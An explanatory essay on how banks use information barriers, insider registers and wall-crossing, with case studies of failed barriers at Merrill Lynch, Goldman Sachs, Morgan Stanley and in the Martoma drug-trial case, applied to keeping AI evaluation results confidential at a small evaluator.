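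Now that the deal is public, the bank can start lifting the restrictions, usually after giving investors a little time to absorb the news. But it shouldn't automatically take both companies off every list. Proskauer notes that some firms stopped monitoring a company once its deal was announced, even though their bankers were still working on the deal. A rival bidder might approach Birch in May, and the bankers would hear about it before the public did.

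The NASD memo set out the minimum that a firm should record at each stage:

| Record | What it must contain | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Date each security went on and came off; a contact who can explain why | Usually none, but compliance staff examine trades closely |
| Restricted list | The same, plus the time of day | Limits or bans trading by the firm and its staff, and some recommendations to customers |
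| Wall-crossing record | The employee's name and department, the date, the companies involved and who asked | The firm monitors the employee as it would an investment banker |
| Investigation record | The security, the start date, the accounts examined and the outcome | None by itself |

The memo does not require a firm to write down why it listed a company, as long as the named contact can explain it later. Not writing it down means one fewer document contains the reason, but the firm then has to rely on the contact's memory.

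### Why a restricted list can reveal the secret

Thousands of employees may see the restricted list, and they can infer confidential information from it. Suppose a bank restricts 20 companies a year, all because it expects a deal, and 18 of the deals go ahead. Anyone who sees Birch appear on the list can be 90% sure that its deal will go ahead. A trader at the bank can't use this directly because the bank has just banned the trade, but they can tip off a friend. Customers can also guess that a share has been restricted if their broker suddenly stops recommending it.

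Adding more names makes the list less informative. If the bank also restricts 180 companies a year for routine reasons, such as a bond sale or a forthcoming research report, the same 18 deals are spread among 200 names, and the chance that a given name is tied to one of them falls to 9%.

Poser describes a different solution, which the SEC proposed in its brief in the Slade case. The bank would restrict a company as soon as it took on work likely to produce inside information, before it had learned anything. If customers knew that the bank always did this, they would learn from a listing only that it had a new client. This works well for a bond sale but badly for Birch, which isn't the bank's client and may not know that anyone wants to buy it. Restricting Birch on 2 March would reveal much of what Alder wants to hide.

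The bank therefore keeps Birch on the watch list for nearly seven weeks and restricts it only when the market is shut. This can hurt its customers, because a broker who knows nothing about the bid may advise one of them to sell Birch at $40 on 14 April, six days before the $50 offer. The bank would have kept the secret properly but given bad advice, which is close to what the customers in the Slade case complained about.

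### Searching for the trade and the message

Compliance staff review trades while a deal is secret and again after it is announced. They check the bank's own accounts, employees' accounts and, at some firms, customers' accounts. Employees who keep an account with another broker must have copies of their statements sent to the bank, and many must ask permission before each personal trade. Some firms reversed any trade made without permission, even if they would have allowed it, and the SEC's staff thought this might be an effective deterrent.

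One purchase of Birch shares in March proves little, so reviewers look for patterns, such as a newly opened account, an account that has never held the share before, or a position that takes up most of somebody's savings. If an assistant's husband bought Birch in March, he might just have been lucky. Luck is a much less likely explanation if he also bought three of the bank's other takeover targets that year.

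A search limited to share trades would miss some of the easiest ways to profit. The SEC (2012) praised firms that also checked trades in options on bonds, funds that hold the share, and credit default swaps, which pay out if a company fails to repay its debts. A trader who expected Alder to borrow heavily for the purchase could use a swap to bet that its debt would look riskier, without trading either company's shares.

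Firms also read staff emails. Most took random samples, and some searched specifically for internal documents sent to outside addresses, according to the 2012 report as quoted by Barrack and colleagues. But Proskauer found that some firms checked only who had sent and received a message, some ignored internal chat rooms, and some never looked at the emails of compliance and IT staff, who may be able to see every deal in the bank.

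Conversations are harder to check, because the register won't show that a banker mentioned Birch to a trader at lunch. The SEC reported a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between people who had confidential information and people who could trade on it. Firms considered these contacts too numerous to record, so they told staff what not to discuss and relied on them to report their own mistakes.

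### Executives above the barrier

A bank's chief executive is responsible for both the bankers and the traders, and a committee of senior managers may have to approve the loan that Alder needs to buy Birch. Banks call these people "above the wall". Merrill Lynch's 1968 policy already made an exception for senior executives.

Suppose the head of trading sits on the loan committee and learns about Heron on 30 March. The next morning, a trader asks to double the bank's holding of Birch. If the executive agrees, the bank will appear to have bought on inside information. If the executive refuses, the trader may wonder why, and even asking "are you sure about Birch?" could be a tip. The safest course is to let a deputy who knows nothing about Heron decide, but the bank must have arranged this in advance, because handing over only that one decision is also a signal.

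Some of the firms examined for the 2012 report neither recorded nor monitored these executives' access to confidential information, although many of the executives managed sales and trading. It was strange that these firms logged the name and date when a junior analyst crossed the wall to answer one question, but might have no record for an executive who knew about every deal in the bank. A bank can't put such an executive behind the barrier, but it can enter them on the register and review their trades.

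### Why analysts need separate protection

The barrier between bankers and analysts has to stop both confidential information and pressure. An analyst who knew the secret would turn a report on Birch into a tip. Bankers who want Alder's business would also like the bank's analyst to be enthusiastic about Alder, and keeping Heron secret doesn't prevent them from saying so.

To limit pressure on analysts, FINRA's Rule 2241 requires firms to stop investment bankers from approving research before publication, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. An analyst can still cross the information wall to help assess a deal, but may not help the bankers pitch for business.

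Research can be inside information too. If the bank's analyst is about to tell customers to buy shares in Alder, a trader who hears about it the night before can buy first. Banks therefore have to keep unpublished research from their traders even when it contains no confidential client information.

### Europe's registers and market soundings

American law leaves the form of the insider register to each firm, but the EU prescribes it. Article 18 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company and anyone acting for it to keep insider lists. In a European version of the merger, Alder and its bank would each keep one. Eubelius' *EU Listing Act update* explains that a list must cover employees with access to the information and outsiders such as advisers and accountants. Each entry gives why the person is on the list and the date and time they gained access. The company must also take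 reasonable steps to have everyone on the list acknowledge their legal duties in writing.

The time of access matters in an investigation. If a lawyer bought Birch shares at 10:15 and opened the Heron file at 11:40, the file did not prompt the purchase. A simpler format has applied since 5 July 2026, according to Arthur Cox (2026), but Britain has not made the same change, so a company listed in both places must now follow two sets of rules.

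The EU has also made it easier to keep a negotiation secret. Since 5 June 2026, companies have had to announce only the final event in a long process, not the intermediate steps, as HSF Kramer explains. Birch could agree a price in principle and wait until the deal was final to announce it, provided it kept the information confidential. Trading on an intermediate step is still illegal, so the people on the list may have to wait longer before trading the shares.

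Article 11 covers market soundings, in which a company or its bank asks selected investors about a possible transaction before announcing it. Suppose Alder needs to sell new shares to pay for Birch. The bank wants to know whether large funds would buy them, but asking a fund manager reveals the deal.

The bank must first consider whether it will be disclosing inside information, and record its conclusion. Under the full Article 11 procedure, it then asks whether the fund manager is willing to receive inside information, before revealing any. It warns that the manager must keep the information confidential and may not trade on it, and records what it discloses. The manager can refuse, and many would if they were planning to trade that week. LexisNexis' *EU Market Abuse Regulation* notes that changes to the sounding rules took effect on 4 December 2024. The full procedure is now optional, but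 following it protects the bank from an accusation that it disclosed the information unlawfully.

American banks had developed similar habits without a detailed rule. Most of those in the 2012 report kept a log of the investors they contacted, and some approached a fund's compliance department first, according to Pinedo. Some relied on a spoken promise of confidentiality, which is hard to prove later. Investors read deal documents in online data rooms, and examiners also found no formal procedures for closing these rooms after a deal ended or for ending access for investors who had lost interest.

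### What a barrier proves in court

Suppose the bank's own trading desk bought Birch shares on 18 March because a trader thought they were cheap. Its bankers had known about the bid for two weeks. If the law attributed the bankers' knowledge to the whole bank, the bank would have bought the shares knowing that a much higher offer was coming.

The SEC first allowed a barrier as a defence in 1980, in Rule 14e-3, which covers trading ahead of tender offers (offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders). Rule 10b5-1 extended the defence to insider trading generally in 2000. The bank has to show that the person who decided to trade was unaware of the information, and that the bank had reasonable policies to prevent such people from trading on inside information. Article 9 of the EU's regulation offers similar protection.

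The bank has to prove both that the trader didn't know the confidential information and that it had reasonable policies to keep such information from traders. Even an excellent barrier doesn't help if a banker told the trader anyway. As evidence, the bank would produce the register without the trader's name on it, the access log for the Heron folder and the trader's notes from before 18 March.

The defence protects the bank, but not an employee who traded on the secret. It also doesn't settle what the bank owes the customer who sold Birch at $40. When the SEC adopted Rule 14e-3, it said that a firm might need to tell customers about its barrier, because the firm would not be using everything it knew on their behalf.

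Poser thought no legal defence was justified because there was too little evidence that barriers worked, and suspected that at some firms they were a convenient fiction. Varn would have accepted the defence where the firm had no strong financial interest of its own, but not for trades with the firm's own money. Rule 10b5-1 allows a broader defence than either of them wanted, since it can protect the trading desk's purchase of Birch.

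## Why have information barriers failed?

Since Poser wrote, regulators and prosecutors have described several failed barriers almost minute by minute. The banks in these cases had written policies that prohibited what their staff did. All of the banks settled, so no court tested the regulators' findings, although Morgan Stanley acknowledged the facts of its case to prosecutors. The failures most like a leak from an AI evaluation happened outside banks, at a drug trial and possibly at Britain's statistics office, because the secret in each case was an unpublished result.

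### Telephones next to the loudspeakers

Merrill Lynch, whose 1968 settlement produced the original barrier, announced large orders from customers such as pension funds over an internal loudspeaker system called a squawk box. If a fund wanted to buy 400,000 shares, a salesperson who heard the announcement might know somebody willing to sell. The announcements left out the customer's name, but anyone who knows a big purchase is coming can buy first and sell at a higher price minutes later, which is called front-running.

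From 2002 to 2004, several Merrill Lynch brokers at three branches let day traders listen to the firm's internal squawk box, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2009). Each day the brokers phoned a day-trading firm and left the receiver beside the box until trading ended. The day traders paid them in commissions and cash.

At 11:09 on 5 September 2003, a Merrill Lynch trader announced over a speaker an order to buy one company's shares. By 11:11, at least 15 day traders had bought 52,400 shares at an average of $25.28. Merrill Lynch bought 405,800 shares for its customer between 11:09 and 11:48, at a higher average price than the day traders had paid, while the day traders sold theirs at an average of $25.43. They made a total of $7,798, roughly $500 each. Profits that small are easy to miss, but the day traders could try the same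 trade whenever they heard another large order.

Merrill Lynch told its brokers that front-running was banned, but it had no written rule about who could have a squawk box. Brokers could get one from the telecommunications department without needing approval from the managers who ran share trading. The firm couldn't identify everyone who was listening, which hampered its own investigations of suspected leaks. In March 2004 a telecommunications consultant warned a colleague that "we can not police the circuit" and that branches could splice the wire and add speakers without anyone knowing.

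The SEC announced in 2009 that the firm had agreed to pay a $7 million penalty. The firm also promised that nobody would get a squawk box (loudspeaker) without written approval from their manager and from the head of US share trading, who would review the list of users, in effect an insider register, every year.

### Goldman Sachs's weekly huddles

The Merrill Lynch brokers broke their firm's rules, but Goldman Sachs itself organised the risky conversations. From 2006 to 2011, its research analysts met its traders every week in "huddles" to share their best short-term trading ideas. From 2007, analysts also phoned about 180 favoured hedge funds and investment managers with ideas from the huddles, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs to pay $22M to settle analyst huddle claims*.

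Analysts may discuss trading ideas with clients, but in doing so they could reveal a forthcoming change in a published rating. At a Goldman huddle in 2008, an analyst said that companies exposed to consumers and small businesses would come under pressure, and named one of them. The next day the analyst got approval to cut that company from "neutral" to "sell", and Goldman published the change the same day (FINRA's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures*). Goldman didn't review the discussions well enough to find out whether the remark was a tip about the downgrade or just an opinion about the economy.

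Analysts also had a reason to talk, because Goldman considered their contributions to the huddles when it assessed their performance, which could affect their pay. An analyst who said nothing about a company because a downgrade was coming risked looking less useful than one who hinted at it.

The Wall Street Journal described the huddles in 2009. After a two-year investigation by the Massachusetts securities regulator, Goldman paid a $10 million fine in 2011 and agreed to end the practice, Bloomberg News reported. In April 2012 it agreed to pay another $22 million, split equally between the SEC and FINRA (SEC, 2012). The SEC said Goldman had created a serious risk of leaks and had not controlled it. FINRA added that the firm had failed to investigate spikes in trading just before it put shares on its "conviction list" of strongest recommendations. Neither regulator identified a trade that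 had definitely come from a tip when announcing the settlements.

### Morgan Stanley's block trades

A private equity firm that wants to sell tens of millions of shares at once often sells the whole block to a bank. The bank pays slightly less than that day's closing price and resells the shares to funds. The seller needs secrecy until the price is fixed, because traders who know about the sale can short the shares, selling borrowed ones in the hope of buying them back for less. This short selling pushes down the closing price and therefore what the seller gets.

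Morgan Stanley advertised its discretion to sellers by showing them examples of rivals' leaks, on what two employees called "bad boy" slides (US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*). Meanwhile, Pawan Passi, who ran the desk that bought the blocks of shares, and a senior colleague were telling hedge funds about forthcoming sales. The funds shorted the shares, then bought from the block to close out their bets. This also suited Morgan Stanley, because it had buyers lined up before it took on the risk of owning the shares.

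At 1:35 pm on 19 March 2019, an investment firm emailed Passi at Morgan Stanley to ask for bids on a block of shares in the landlord Invitation Homes, and thanked him for protecting its confidentiality. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024), Passi phoned a hedge fund manager in London within the same minute. Between 2:10 and 4:03 the manager sold short 950,000 shares, worth about $22.2 million, and the price fell 1.3%. Morgan Stanley then bought 43 million shares. If the leak caused the whole fall, it cost the seller about $13 million, but the price could have dropped for other reasons.

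A tip could be very short. In June 2018 a seller invited Morgan Stanley to bid for a block of shares in Canada Goose, which makes winter coats. Thirty-five minutes later a hedge fund trader called Passi's colleague to ask what to focus on, and the colleague replied, "How is your store of cold weather jackets". The trader made about $760,000. Morgan Stanley, which had leaked the sale, lost the bid to another bank.

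Some sellers suspected a leak. In May 2021, Passi told the founder of a New York fund about a planned sale of shares in Star Bulk, a shipping company. The fund, which had never traded Star Bulk, began shorting the shares that day. Three days later the price fell 6.8%. The seller postponed the sale and asked Passi whether Morgan Stanley had leaked it. Passi lied, and the sale went ahead the following week. In June the seller came back with another block of shares, and Passi leaked that sale too.

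Morgan Stanley's policy clearly prohibited all this. Every year, Passi was trained on it and every employee had to certify their compliance. The bank did not record most of the calls that prosecutors later quoted. Prosecutors obtained them during their own investigation. Morgan Stanley did not voluntarily disclose the conduct, so it got no disclosure credit (US Department of Justice).

The SEC counted 28 tainted trades that had earned Morgan Stanley $138.3 million. The bank agreed to pay more than $249 million in total, including an $83 million penalty (SEC, 2024). It fired Passi and the colleague. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank and deferred their case against Passi (US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, 2024).

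### How a consulting job defeated a signed promise

Sidney Gilman, a professor of neurology at the University of Michigan, was in much the same position as an outside evaluator of an AI model. He chaired the committee that monitored the safety of bapineuzumab, an experimental Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing. His contract with Elan made everything it told him confidential, and the committee's rules also required strict confidentiality.

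He also worked for an expert network, a company that sells investors phone calls with specialists. It paid him about $1,000 an hour. The network trained him in securities law, reminded him not to share unpublished information, and listed the drug as a topic he was "not allowed to discuss", according to the SEC's *Amended Complaint*.

One of Gilman's clients was Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund group SAC Capital. The SEC counted 42 consultations between them, and alleged that Gilman came to see Martoma as a friend and pupil. By 2007 they were scheduling calls around the safety committee's meetings. They spoke the day after one meeting and about three hours after others. When a meeting was delayed, Gilman suggested postponing their call until there was "more to discuss".

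The ban on discussing bapineuzumab failed because the network relied on the two men to say what each call was about. They told the network they were discussing a conference abstract or multiple sclerosis. Before one call about the drug's side effects, Gilman suggested giving Parkinson's disease as the topic. In his own calendar, however, he wrote that a call on 13 July 2008 would cover the drug's serious side effects.

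Gilman had seen safety data but did not know whether the drug worked until mid-July, when Elan showed him the full results because he was going to present them at a conference on 29 July. He noticed two major weaknesses. *United States v. Martoma* (2017), from the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what followed. Gilman spoke to Martoma for about 90 minutes on 17 July, and two days later Martoma visited him in Michigan to go through the slides. The next morning, Martoma asked to speak to SAC's owner, Steven Cohen.

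SAC and its affiliate held more than $700 million of Elan and Wyeth shares. They began selling the next day, then bet that the prices would fall. When the results came out, Elan's shares fell about 42% and Wyeth's about 12%. SAC made $80.3 million and avoided losses of $194.6 million. Martoma's bonus that year was more than $9 million. Gilman earned about $108,000 from all his consultations with the group between 2006 and 2009, or 0.04% of what his information was worth to SAC.

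The money was still significant to him, because Elan paid him only about $79,000 for his work on the drug in 2007 and 2008. Joel Ross, a doctor and investigator on the same trial, also talked to Martoma. He charged about $1,500 an hour and told Martoma how his patients were responding.

A relationship like this makes a promise of confidentiality hard to keep. The investor pays for the expert's judgement about a disease, and the expert's best information about that disease comes from the secret trial. Even an honest expert would struggle to discuss how promising a type of drug is while ignoring results they saw that morning. The SEC described rules against disclosing the results, but no rule that kept Gilman from advising investors. Checking for outside work would have been far easier for Elan than monitoring his phone calls.

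The SEC and prosecutors brought charges in November 2012, more than four years after the trades. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and he was sentenced to nine years in prison, one of the longest terms ever for insider trading (Law360, 2017). HSF Kramer (2012) reported that Gilman cooperated in return for a non-prosecution agreement. He repaid more than $234,000, including interest, according to BioCentury's *SEC charges Gilman in $276M insider trading case*.

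### Early looks at British statistics

Until July 2017, British ministers and officials could see many official statistics 24 hours before everyone else. Some of these figures affect the value of the pound. If inflation is unexpectedly high, for example, traders may expect higher interest rates and buy pounds, so someone who knows the figure in advance can buy first.

Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, looked for signs of informed trading in currency futures. In an ordinary market, price movements just before a release shouldn't predict whether the figure will beat forecasts. Up to 2017, they found strong evidence of informed trading before releases of consumer price, industrial production and retail sales figures. The price movements before releases weakened after officials lost their early access.

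The Office for National Statistics (ONS) tried stricter rules for early access to its statistics before ending that access. In December 2016, John Pullinger, the national statistician, told his board that more and more people were getting early access and that this was damaging public trust. The office tightened its controls in March 2017, but by June Pullinger had decided that the changes were "not successfully dealing with the risks" (*ONS scraps pre-release access for ministers*, Public Finance, 2017). *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017) set out the decision to end early access, which took effect on 1 July.

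A few people kept their access. Some Treasury staff still see the public finance figures early because they help to compile and check them (HM Treasury's *Public Sector Finances National Statistics*, 2017). The ONS has also made an exception for the Bank of England. Most of the people who lost access read the figures but didn't help to produce them.

Leaks are not the only possible explanation for the price movements, although Techne's *Documenting information leakages*, a university account of the research, claims they are. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2018) found a similar pattern before nine of the 20 American announcements that move markets. Prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes early, which accounted for about 40% of the total adjustment. Leaks could be the cause, but some traders may simply forecast the figures better than the published consensus.

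The British evidence is more persuasive because early access ended on a known date, and good forecasters could still forecast afterwards. But it compares one country before and after a single change, and the currency market may have changed in other ways over the same period. Prices also can't show who traded. The study indicates that a leak from officials is likely, but it doesn't identify who leaked.

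### Do banks' trades show that information leaks?

Enforcement cases don't show how common leaks are, because regulators only see the ones that somebody notices. Economists have tried to find out by checking whether institutions with confidential information about a company do unusually well when they trade its shares. They often measure this by the abnormal return, the part of a share's gain or loss that movements in the wider market don't explain.

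*Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information* (Ivashina and Sun, 2011) studied investment managers who also held corporate loans. A company that renegotiates a loan gives its lenders private information about its finances. When managers took part in a renegotiation and then traded the company's shares, their trades beat other managers' trades by about 5.4 percentage points a year.

Takeovers show a similar pattern. Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov (2009), in *Investment Banks as Insiders and the Market for Corporate Control*, found that banking groups advising a bidder tended to own shares in the target before the bid became public. Bidders paid higher premiums when these stakes were larger.

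Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber had better data for *Know Your Customer*, because they could match German banks' individual trades with their loans. In the two weeks before important news about a borrower, the banks tended to buy its shares if the news was good and sell them if it was bad, then reverse the trades soon afterwards. They did this even when the news was unscheduled. Their expertise in particular industries or companies didn't explain the pattern.

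Brokers seem to leak orders too, as they did at Merrill Lynch. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues, 2019) studied funds that had to sell large holdings quickly. Other clients of the broker handling the sale were more likely to sell alongside the fund than to buy from it. These clients made about 0.25% over ten days, and the fund's selling costs rose by 40%.

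*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) provides the main evidence against the view that barriers have failed. It used records showing which broker handled each trade to check whether banks or their clients traded ahead of takeovers and earnings news when the bank was likely to have inside information. It found little evidence that they did. Barriers may have worked at these banks, or institutions may have been reluctant to use inside information where investigators could trace it.

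These results conflict partly because abnormal returns are an imperfect sign of a leak. A bank that has lent to shipping companies for 20 years may pick shipping shares well without using confidential information. Public information can also explain a well-timed trade. Early investors in a newly listed company usually have to wait a set period before they sell, and the date it ends is public, so a trader may guess that a block sale is coming.

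The telephone calls proved the leak in the Star Bulk case. The share price alone could have been misleading. The seller was suspicious because the shares fell 6.8% while those of similar companies did not, but Star Bulk had just announced its quarterly earnings, which could have caused the fall.

The same methods can also miss real leaks. Many studies use the holdings that American investment managers report at the end of each quarter. Those reports leave out short positions and any position opened and closed within the quarter. Passi's hedge funds could have traded on his tips for years without those trades appearing in this data. A client with a tip from one bank can also trade through another, which would hide the connection from Griffin and colleagues.

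Taken together, the studies make it likely that some information gets through banks' barriers. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much, and they can't show how much more would get through without them.

### What went wrong

In each case that ended in charges, a rule or control already in place should have prevented or caught the leak.

| Cause | Clearest case | What was already in place |
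|---|---|---|
| Too many recipients | Merrill Lynch's squawk boxes | Brokers could share orders only for genuine business purposes |
| Informal talk | Morgan Stanley's phone calls to hedge funds | Staff had to keep planned block trades confidential |
| Senior people whom nobody checked | Passi, the head of the desk | Annual training and a signed certificate of compliance |
| A vague test of what is material | The analyst's remark at Goldman's 2008 huddle | A general policy against misusing inside information |
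| Policies that nobody enforced | Morgan Stanley's trading alerts | Software that flagged suspicious trades |
| Pay that rewards sharing | Gilman's consulting work | A signed confidentiality agreement, training and a list of banned topics |

The number of recipients matters partly because a leak is harder to trace when more people have the information. Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives*, studied 79 companies and found that when bad news was coming, the price of insuring a company's debt often moved before its share price. The pattern was stronger for companies that dealt with more banks. Those companies may differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if each extra bank were another possible source of leaks.

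Informal talk is hard to control, even inside one building. In a separate case, the SEC found that Merrill Lynch had seated traders who invested the firm's own money on the same floor as the staff handling customers' orders. The firm had promised customers a strict need-to-know rule, but between 2003 and 2005 those traders got order details from the staff and traded on them. At Morgan Stanley, Passi's colleague was sharing a holiday rental in the Hamptons with one of the hedge fund traders.

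Morgan Stanley's rules covered Passi despite his seniority, but his colleagues trusted him to comply. For some block trades, the law restricted the bank from lining up buyers in advance, and staff signed letters assuring sellers that the bank had complied. They assumed that Passi had followed the law, and the bank had no process for checking. Even his supervisor was unfamiliar with the restriction or misunderstood it.

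Morgan Stanley, like Goldman, had trouble deciding what counted as material. Passi's desk sometimes asked the bank's traders to help price a block. If the sale had to be registered with the SEC, the desk wall-crossed those traders, which barred them from trading the shares. For unregistered sales it usually didn't, even though news of a large sale could move the price in either case. The bank's policy on approaching investors was more cautious, since staff were supposed to treat information as material if they had any doubt.

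Morgan Stanley's software flagged one suspicious position. On 16 and 17 February 2021, the bank's traders shorted a company's shares while Passi's desk was negotiating to buy a block of them. The negotiations were inside information, and they had begun before the market closed. Almost a year later, the reviewer dismissed the alert, wrongly reasoning that nobody could have traded on inside information during market hours because the sale had happened overnight.

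In 2003, Goldman paid more than $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over inside information about US Treasury bonds that it had obtained from outside consultants. The SEC found that Goldman's general policy should have specifically mentioned consultants as a source of inside information. Despite this warning, Goldman started the huddles three years later without adequate rules for them.

Money can corrupt a whole business as well as one person. Passi's desk brought in about $1.4 billion from block trades in under four years, and his leaks made those trades safer for Morgan Stanley. In August 2021, an employee on the trading side asked him why so many funds were "set up" for every block, and he blamed another bank. That same day, a different seller told him that its share price "smells fishy". Morgan Stanley wrote a new policy for block trades only after it learned that the Justice Department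 was investigating.

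## What would an information barrier around an AI evaluation look like?

Most of a bank's controls would work at an AI evaluator, but several would need changes, and a restricted list could reveal the secret it is meant to protect. Evaluators have published some rules, mostly about who may see confidential material, but almost nothing about insider registers, wall-crossing or watch lists, so the case for those has to come from finance.

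### How many people need to know?

A need-to-know rule carries over with little change. At METR, only the researchers evaluating a model can send it prompts or see its answers, and each evaluation gets its own secret copy of the agent and analysis code. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy by default, and staff have to justify lowering it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also recommend time limits, so that access ends with the task. Their report grew out of workshops that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held in late 2025.

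A leak becomes much more likely as more people receive the results. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 5% with 10 people and 63% with 200.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and real leaks are not independent. One wrong setting on a shared chat channel could expose what all 10 people wrote there, and people may talk more freely after seeing a colleague do so without consequences. The formula also uses the same 0.5% for careful and careless people.

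It is still useful for comparing decisions. Dropping two of 10 testers lowers the chance of a leak from 4.9% to 3.9%, which isn't worth it if one of them would have found a serious flaw. If a developer cuts its own access list from 200 people to 50, the chance falls from 63% to 22%. If it keeps all 200 and adds a 10-person evaluator, the chance rises only to 65%, or to 70% if each outsider is four times as likely to leak as an employee. On these numbers, the risk of a leak is a weak reason to keep outside evaluators away.

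Code names work less well for AI models than for mergers. A bank's "Project Heron" could involve any of thousands of companies, but perhaps half a dozen developers make models that evaluators would guard this closely. A model's writing style may also give away its maker. Code names still help if someone overhears a conversation, and METR staff consistently say "playful-panda lab" instead of the developer's name, even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

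### The register and the person who keeps it

An insider register for an evaluation would be short. It should list each person and what they know, because people need different confidential information to do their jobs. A tester needs to see a model's cyber scores but not its launch date, while an editor who schedules the report may need only the date.

A list of who can open the files is not enough, because it leaves out people who learned something in conversation. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may informally tell embedded evaluators things they wouldn't put in a document, including worries they haven't raised with managers. An evaluator who learns a launch date this way should be able to add it to the register without getting anyone into trouble. METR already encourages this sort of honesty by asking staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, keeping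 a log of slips and near misses, and praising people who handle secrets carefully.

A large bank's control room keeps its registers. A small nonprofit has no compliance department, so it could appoint a control officer to do this, perhaps an operations manager who isn't testing the model, with a deputy to cover holidays. The officer needs the power to refuse or suspend anyone's access, including the director's. Since the officer knows about every project, a board member should check the officer's own entries. Several nonprofits could share a professional officer, but that person would then hold confidential information from all of them.

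### An expert can't forget what a model can do

Wall-crossing works well for bringing people inside the barrier. Before giving any details, the control officer asks a researcher whether they will accept confidential information about an unreleased model, and explains what they won't be able to do afterwards. A researcher who is about to publish a forecast of AI progress might reasonably decline.

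Returning to normal work after crossing the wall is harder for an AI evaluator than for a bank analyst. An analyst who crossed the wall for a takeover can return once the deal is public, because everyone now knows what the analyst knew. An evaluator who watched an unreleased model find a new way around a safeguard will still remember it when testing a rival's model next month, and might accidentally reveal it in a public comment. METR tells staff not to say, outside official statements, that every developer is still far from managing a particular task. Listeners could reasonably assume that such a remark was based on inside knowledge.

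The control officer therefore has to lift restrictions item by item. On launch day, the developer's name, the date and the published scores stop being secret, but a working bypass, the results from a helpful-only version and anything about training methods remain secret.

A bank's control room can lift the bank's own restrictions, but an evaluator can't decide alone that a developer's secret is now public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. SecureBio's reasonable compromise is to send developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but to give them no authority to remove unfavourable results. A control officer could use the same exchange to get a written list of what staff may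 now discuss.

### One result can affect hundreds of companies

A bank that learns about a merger usually has two companies to put on its lists, but an AI model's strong score on a cyber evaluation could matter to the developer, its large shareholders, its chip suppliers, its rivals and every publicly traded cybersecurity company.

A restricted list, which names the companies staff may not trade, would reveal each evaluation result if it changed in response. If a 12-person nonprofit suddenly added 40 security companies to its list, the whole staff would know what the new model was good at. A permanent list that applies to all staff, whatever they are testing, reveals nothing about the results, so it belongs in the nonprofit's general rules on personal trading.

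An AI developer or evaluator could monitor prediction-market contracts on launch dates, since anyone can see the prices. The law firm Fenwick's *Prediction Markets Are Creating a New Insider Trading Frontier* recommends that drug companies monitor contracts linked to them. A sudden price change might come from a rumour or a lucky guess, so it is only a reason to investigate. A watch list of shares would achieve little, because an evaluator has no trading desk to monitor and normally can't see its employees' brokerage accounts.

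Monitoring access to models can also miss a theft. In March 2026, an attacker stole a key that METR used for public models and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). The theft didn't stand out because METR's tests use so much computing and produce so many odd error messages. An evaluator that writes down the expected usage before each test has a better chance of noticing unauthorized use.

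### Friends and rival findings

Separating people at work, as a bank can do by putting its bankers and traders on different floors, is not enough in AI evaluation, because the field is small and a tester's flatmate may work for a rival developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, for being lenient about ties between family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman is mainly worried about biased evaluations, but secrets can leak through the same ties. A nonprofit can ask people to declare close ties to AI companies before they get access to confidential information, and the control officer can then choose another tester or stop the tester from working at home.

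Evaluators also need to compare findings, which bankers working on separate mergers seldom do. A score of 70% could come from a very capable model or a faulty test, and the quickest way to find out which may be to ask a colleague who tested a rival's model. METR shares its tasks, methods and infrastructure more widely among its staff than it shares facts about unreleased models. A tester can therefore report a bug in a task without saying which model they were testing when they found it.

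If that isn't enough, the control officer could put one senior reviewer on both registers, and the reviewer would tell each team only whether its test looked sound. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer could share certain information with only part of an auditing team. Both arrangements make mistakes harder to catch because fewer people can check the work.

An evaluator sometimes needs outside advice. SecureBio, for example, may consult people in academia, civil society and government about whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. If it can't describe the hazard in general terms, it has to add each adviser to the register.

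The table separates what organisations have published from what is inferred here from banking practice.

| Control | Published source | Inferred from finance |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know groups | METR, Apollo Research, Hurel and colleagues | Separate groups for scores and launch dates |
| Code names | METR | Nothing further |
| Insider register | None | All of it |
| Control officer | None for this role, though METR has hired a security lead | A named person who approves access and keeps the register |
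| Wall-crossing | None | Asking for consent before revealing anything |
| Watch list | Fenwick, for drug companies | Watching launch-date contracts |
| Restricted list | None | One permanent list for all staff |
| Monitoring | METR, for access to its systems | Checking suspicious bets against the register |
| Formal release | SecureBio, for what goes in a report | Releasing staff item by item |

### Six weeks at a 12-person evaluator

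Saltmarsh is an invented nonprofit with 12 staff: a director, an operations manager who is also the control officer, a systems administrator, an editor and eight researchers. Ostler, an invented AI developer, wants Saltmarsh to test the hacking abilities of its next model.

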